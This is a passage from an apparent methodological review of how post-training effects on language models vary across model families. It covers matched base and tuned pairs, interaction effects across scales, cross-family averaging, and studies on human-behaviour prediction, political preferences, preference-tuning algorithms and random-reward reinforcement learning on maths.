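Outsiders can still study preference tuning by applying it themselves, either to another public base model or to the finished model, which they can then compare with the version they downloaded. The starting model affects the result. When Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated their experiments on instruction-tuned models instead of base models, the scores after SFT changed by only 0.02 on average. The scores after DPO and reinforcement learning changed more, probably because the instruction-tuned models already had political leanings. Tuning a finished model further therefore shows how additional tuning changes that model, but gives only indirect evidence about what the developer's own tuning did.

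Studying a developer's own tuning requires the developer's help. The developer could give outside researchers access to the starting checkpoint, or run both checkpoints on the same benchmark and publish the scores, as OpenAI did when it compared InstructGPT with its SFT model. Publishing scores doesn't require releasing weights, but readers have to trust the developer's choice of prompts, format and training run.

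## Whether a result from one family holds in others

Even a perfect matched pair supports a claim about one lineage only. Statisticians use the word "interaction" for a difference in the size or direction of a tuning effect from one base model to another. For P and Q, the two invented families, it is

$$\big[S_1(P)-S_0(P)\big]-\big[S_1(Q)-S_0(Q)\big] = 15-2 = 13$$

If both developers used the same tuning recipe, the 13 points come from the base models, apart from chance. Otherwise, they also include the difference between the recipes. Most of the evidence comes from released models, which each developer tuned with its own recipe.

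### How the scale changes the answer

The size of an interaction depends on the units. In the earlier example of answers A and B, the same reward raised the probability of B by 13 points in one model and by 9 in the other, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is none in odds, because the reward doubled the odds of B in both models. Percentage points are the better unit for a company that counts satisfied customers, and odds are better for a researcher who wants to know whether the same reward had the same effect.

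*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their own base models in 100 pairwise judgements at each size. Fine-tuning helped even the stronger base models, but the fine-tuned versions won by a smaller margin because the base models' answers were already competitive. The smaller margin alone doesn't show that the stronger models learned less from fine-tuning.

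Some interactions appear on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. This happens when tuning raises one model's score and lowers another's, or when two models have equal scores before tuning and different scores after it. The difference between P's and Q's gains depends on the scale. It remains in odds, which tuning multiplied by 1.83 for P and 1.09 for Q, but another such scale would make the two gains equal.

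*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports an effect of post-training that changes direction between models. It divides the effect of a person's country on a model's choices when the person's stated preference is relevant to the question by the effect when it is not. Post-training lowered this ratio from 1.18 to 0.76 in Tülu and from 0.98 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5. It also lowered the ratio in Qwen3, but raised it in Qwen3.5. A prediction based on the first three pairs, two of them also Qwen models, would have been wrong for Qwen3.5.

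### Averaging over many pairs

The remedy is to repeat the matched comparison in many families and analyse the differences. Let d be the effect of tuning in pair i of family f:

$$d_{fi} = \mu + u_f + e_{fi}$$

Here μ is the average effect across families, u is how far one family departs from that average, and e is everything particular to the pair, including noise. If u has standard deviation τ and e has standard deviation σ, the average over F families with n pairs each has variance

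$$\frac{\tau^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Fn}$$

Suppose the standard deviation between families (τ) and the standard deviation between pairs within a family (σ) are both 5 points. The standard error of the average effect across families is then 5.1 points with 32 pairs from one family, but 2.0 points with four pairs from each of eight families. Adding pairs from the same family reduces only the error from σ. τ is also useful to know because it shows how far the next family is likely to fall from the average.

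Researchers can also count how many pairs moved in each direction. The count doesn't depend on the scale, but it gives tiny and huge effects the same weight.

### Predicting decisions in games

Shapira and colleagues used such a count for their 120 pairs and 10,050 human decisions. For each type of game, they recorded which model in each pair made predictions that correlated better with people's decisions. They left out pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3.

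They also tested two simpler settings. In a one-shot matrix game, two players each choose once between two options, and a table gives the payoffs. In a lottery problem, one person chooses between two gambles.

| | Base model predicted better | Tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
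| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the multi-round games by 213 to 22, or nearly 10 to 1. They still won 5.0 to 1 when both models received the same plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's template, so the chat template doesn't explain their advantage.

Base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, from 17–0 for Llama to 5–3 for SmolLM. Qwen supplies 32 of the 120 pairs and could have dominated the total, but base models won 85% of the Qwen comparisons and 84% of those in the other six families. These family counts need some caution because they include 33 wins for tuned models, more than the 22 in the overall total, so they must come from a different selection of comparisons.

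The reported significance level, below 10⁻⁴⁰, is also too strong because it treats all 235 comparisons as independent, although one pair can supply up to four of them and many pairs share a family. A more cautious test counts each of the seven families once. If each family were equally likely to go in either direction, all seven would agree by chance one time in 64.

Not every pair is strictly matched, either. Shapira and colleagues required only that the same organisation had released both models. Their list pairs one CodeLlama chat model with both a general base model and a version specialised in Python, but the chat model can have been tuned from only one of them.

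The effect of tuning varied widely. In bargaining, tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with human decisions from 0.45 to −0.03 but left OLMoE's unchanged at 0.43. For Qwen3-0.6B, tuning lowered the correlation in bargaining from 0.40 to 0.11 but raised it in negotiation from 0.32 to 0.40.

Whether tuned or base models predicted better also depended on the round of bargaining. In the first round, tuned models did better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models did better in 82 pairs and tuned models in 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model towards norms about how people ought to act. This improves prediction when people follow the norms and worsens it once they start reacting to each other.

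The one-shot games support this. Game theory's textbook prediction for them is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Human choices correlated with this prediction at 0.62, the tuned models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. If tuning had simply damaged the models, they should have become worse at the one-shot games too.

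### Why approval and prediction can part ways

An invented example shows how tuning can please voters and still make predictions worse. Suppose a player receives a modest offer, sometimes after a polite exchange and sometimes after an insult:

| Chance of accepting | After a polite exchange | After an insult |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | 80% | 30% |
| Base model's prediction | 70% | 40% |
| Tuned model's prediction | 85% | 85% |

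Suppose also that the people who judge answers approve of calm acceptance after both the polite exchange and the insult. Tuning then raises the model's score on a preference benchmark. The error in its prediction falls from 10 points to 5 after the polite exchange but grows from 10 points to 55 after the insult.

The tuned model also no longer distinguishes the two situations, so its predictions have no correlation with what people do across them. Raising every prediction by the same amount would have left the correlation unchanged. The drops in correlation that Shapira and colleagues measured therefore mean that tuned models became worse at predicting when people would accept. In some cases the correlation became negative, as it did for Llama 3.1 70B in bargaining, where it went from 0.39 to −0.27.

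### A wider set of experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads a participant's session and is scored on how much probability it gave to each response the participant made.

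The researchers compared Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models with their base models. They calculated the standardised difference (Cohen's d) within each experiment and averaged it over experiments. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by 0.11, models trained to reason by 0.14 and models adapted to images by 0.07. The base model did better in almost every comparison, across all three families.

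These effects are consistent but small. If the scores followed bell curves, a difference of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the tuned model was worse than a random one from the base model about 53% of the time. The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. An estimate from one generation may therefore not hold for the next, even from the same developer.

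Tuned models might have lost points only because they put too much probability on their top answer. Binz and colleagues checked this by scoring whether that answer matched the participant's, which ignores confidence. The tuned models were worse on this measure too. Using the chat template lowered their scores further.

The two studies disagree about risky choice. Binz and colleagues found that tuned models predicted worse in every area of psychology they examined, including risky choice, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models predicted lottery choices better. The difference could come from the Psych-201 transcripts, which include a participant's earlier choices in the session, so many of the tasks may resemble the later rounds of a game more than a single lottery. It could also come from the scoring, since Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with the share of people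 who chose each gamble, not with individual responses. Neither study tested these explanations.

Training after pretraining can improve predictions. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection. The fine-tuning improved its predictions of behaviour in new tasks by 0.28. The loss in ordinary assistants therefore seems to come from what developers train them to do.

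### Country preferences from seven developers

The size of the effect varied more in a study of how models judge disputes between countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested a base model of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and its chat version from each of seven developers. In a typical scenario, one country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the model chooses which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which country acted less justifiably. They kept 31 scenarios in which the models usually answered the two questions consistently.

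The score is the log-odds of favouring China, where 0 is neutral. These are the results in English:

| Developer and model | Change from base to chat | Chat model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | +3.06 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | +1.36 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.72 |
| Mistral, Meta and Google | −0.72 to −2.04 | All below 0 |

Qwen's odds of favouring China were about 21 times as high after post-training as in its base model. The base model was close to neutral, which is good evidence that this preference became visible only in post-training. But a researcher who tested only Qwen would have greatly overestimated the shift in other Chinese developers' models.

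Six of the seven changes favoured the developer's own side. This is suggestive, but if both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur one time in eight. A test that also uses the sizes of the changes gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032). If changes that favour the developer's side count as positive, the average is 1.16 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so an eighth developer's model could easily show no change or one in the opposite direction.

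Two of the pairs are also hard to interpret. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the allowed answers. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instructions. Without these two pairs, four of the five remaining changes favour the developer's side.

Each developer used its own data and methods, so the table can't show whether these or the base model caused the variation. Documentation rarely settles the question. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares developers' descriptions of post-training with changes in how models weigh personal preference against cultural norms. The descriptions offer plausible explanations but don't reveal the full training data or what the developers rewarded.

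Post-training recipes can produce differences by themselves. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines models that share a base model but were post-trained differently, and finds that they gave in to pressure on different questions. A model's own DPO checkpoint predicted most of this pattern, a model tuned differently from the same base predicted far less, and the base model predicted least.

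### The same recipes on different base models

A stronger experiment applies every recipe to every base model. If recipes a and b both start from the same checkpoint, the interaction is the change in a's lead over b from one base model to another:

$$\big[S_a(P)-S_b(P)\big]-\big[S_a(Q)-S_b(Q)\big]$$

The developers' own recipes no longer affect the answer, provided that the experiment starts from models with no earlier assistant training.

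Some results hold across families. In the survey-opinion experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues applied the same five training sequences to Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models. All three exaggerated the imbalance of opinion in their training data. If 70% of the examples favored one group's side, the trained model's answers typically favored that side on more than 70% of the questions covered in training. The size of this effect depended more on the training sequence than on the base model.

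Other results change from one base model to the next. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), using the same code and data for every algorithm. The percentages of problems solved include these:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
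| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of the three methods at the smaller sizes and the best at 7B, while SFT went from first or joint first to last. Li attributes the reversal to size, but there is only one model at each size. The 3B model also had unusual trouble with the answer format. Before training, it solved 62.9% of the problems under a looser rule for finding the answer, but only 10.7% when the answer had to be in the right format.

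Formatting also explains most of SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B. Under the looser rule, SimPO would score about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%. SimPO still caught up from almost 16 points behind at 1.5B, but it was barely better than SFT at solving the problems.

Li also trained 20 variants of DPO on the 1.5B model, with five seeds each. None significantly beat the original, though the best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher. This is only weak evidence that the variants perform equally, because correcting for 19 comparisons made the test strict and DPO's own scores varied by 2.3 points between seeds. All of the models came from one brand, and Alibaba had already trained them as assistants.

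Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used preference benchmarks and more than one family. They started from pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, applied SFT on the same chat data, and then tried eight preference-tuning algorithms on UltraFeedback. They searched for good settings for each algorithm. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult prompts, the best algorithm for each base model gave these win rates:

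| | After SFT | After preference tuning | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.4% | 6.8% | 5.4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 21.5% | 18.9 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 22.3% | 19.9 | 12 |

The comparison also depends on the scale used. The 8B Llama gained 3.5 times as many points as the 3B Llama, but the factor by which its odds improved was only about twice as large. The two mid-sized models resemble each other more than the two Llamas do, so on this evidence size predicts the result better than family does.

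Four of the algorithms, including DPO and SimPO, are pairwise, meaning they train on the gap between the better answer's score and the worse one's. The other four are pointwise and raise the better answer's score and lower the worse one's separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise algorithms scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. With Mistral, every pairwise algorithm also beat every pointwise one. With Llama 3.2 3B, the results overlapped too much to separate the groups.

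Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the difference appears when a task is moderately hard for a model. In their account, pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt, which doesn't change their order. A small model on a hard task has no capacity to spare for this, and a model with an easy task has plenty. They support this explanation with further experiments, though three base models are few for establishing the levels of difficulty at which the difference appears and disappears.

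Settings can matter as much as the algorithm. Adjusting one constant, β, improved the pointwise algorithm ASFT by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. Li instead used the published default settings for each DPO variant. SimPO came last among those variants on maths but first on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks and models differ, so settings may not fully explain the change in rank. Still, a recipe that performs poorly on a new base model may only need different settings.

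### Random rewards and one family's mathematics

Reinforcement learning on maths problems provides the clearest example of why a result from one family may not hold in others. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

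*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same result. Random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They barely helped the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model, so the result didn't hold even within the same lineage.

The matched comparison itself was sound, since the Qwen model really did score higher after training. It is less clear why a random reward helped, and researchers have proposed several explanations:

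- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers.
- **Clipping.** The training algorithm limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update, often to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 2% can then rise only to 2.4%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Random updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
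- **Formatting.** The starting score may have been too low because the prompt format didn't suit the base model.

The claim that only Qwen benefits from random rewards is now disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains in some Llama models and calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything directly. They argue that a model's strength helps determine whether random rewards work. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and finds that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. The effect depends on both the starting model and the prompt, so testing one model from each family would not settle which families benefit.

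A random-reward run can also serve as a placebo. It starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same prompts and number of updates, but its rewards are unrelated to the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded and 21.4 points with the placebo, which leaves 7.7 points as the benefit of rewarding correct answers.
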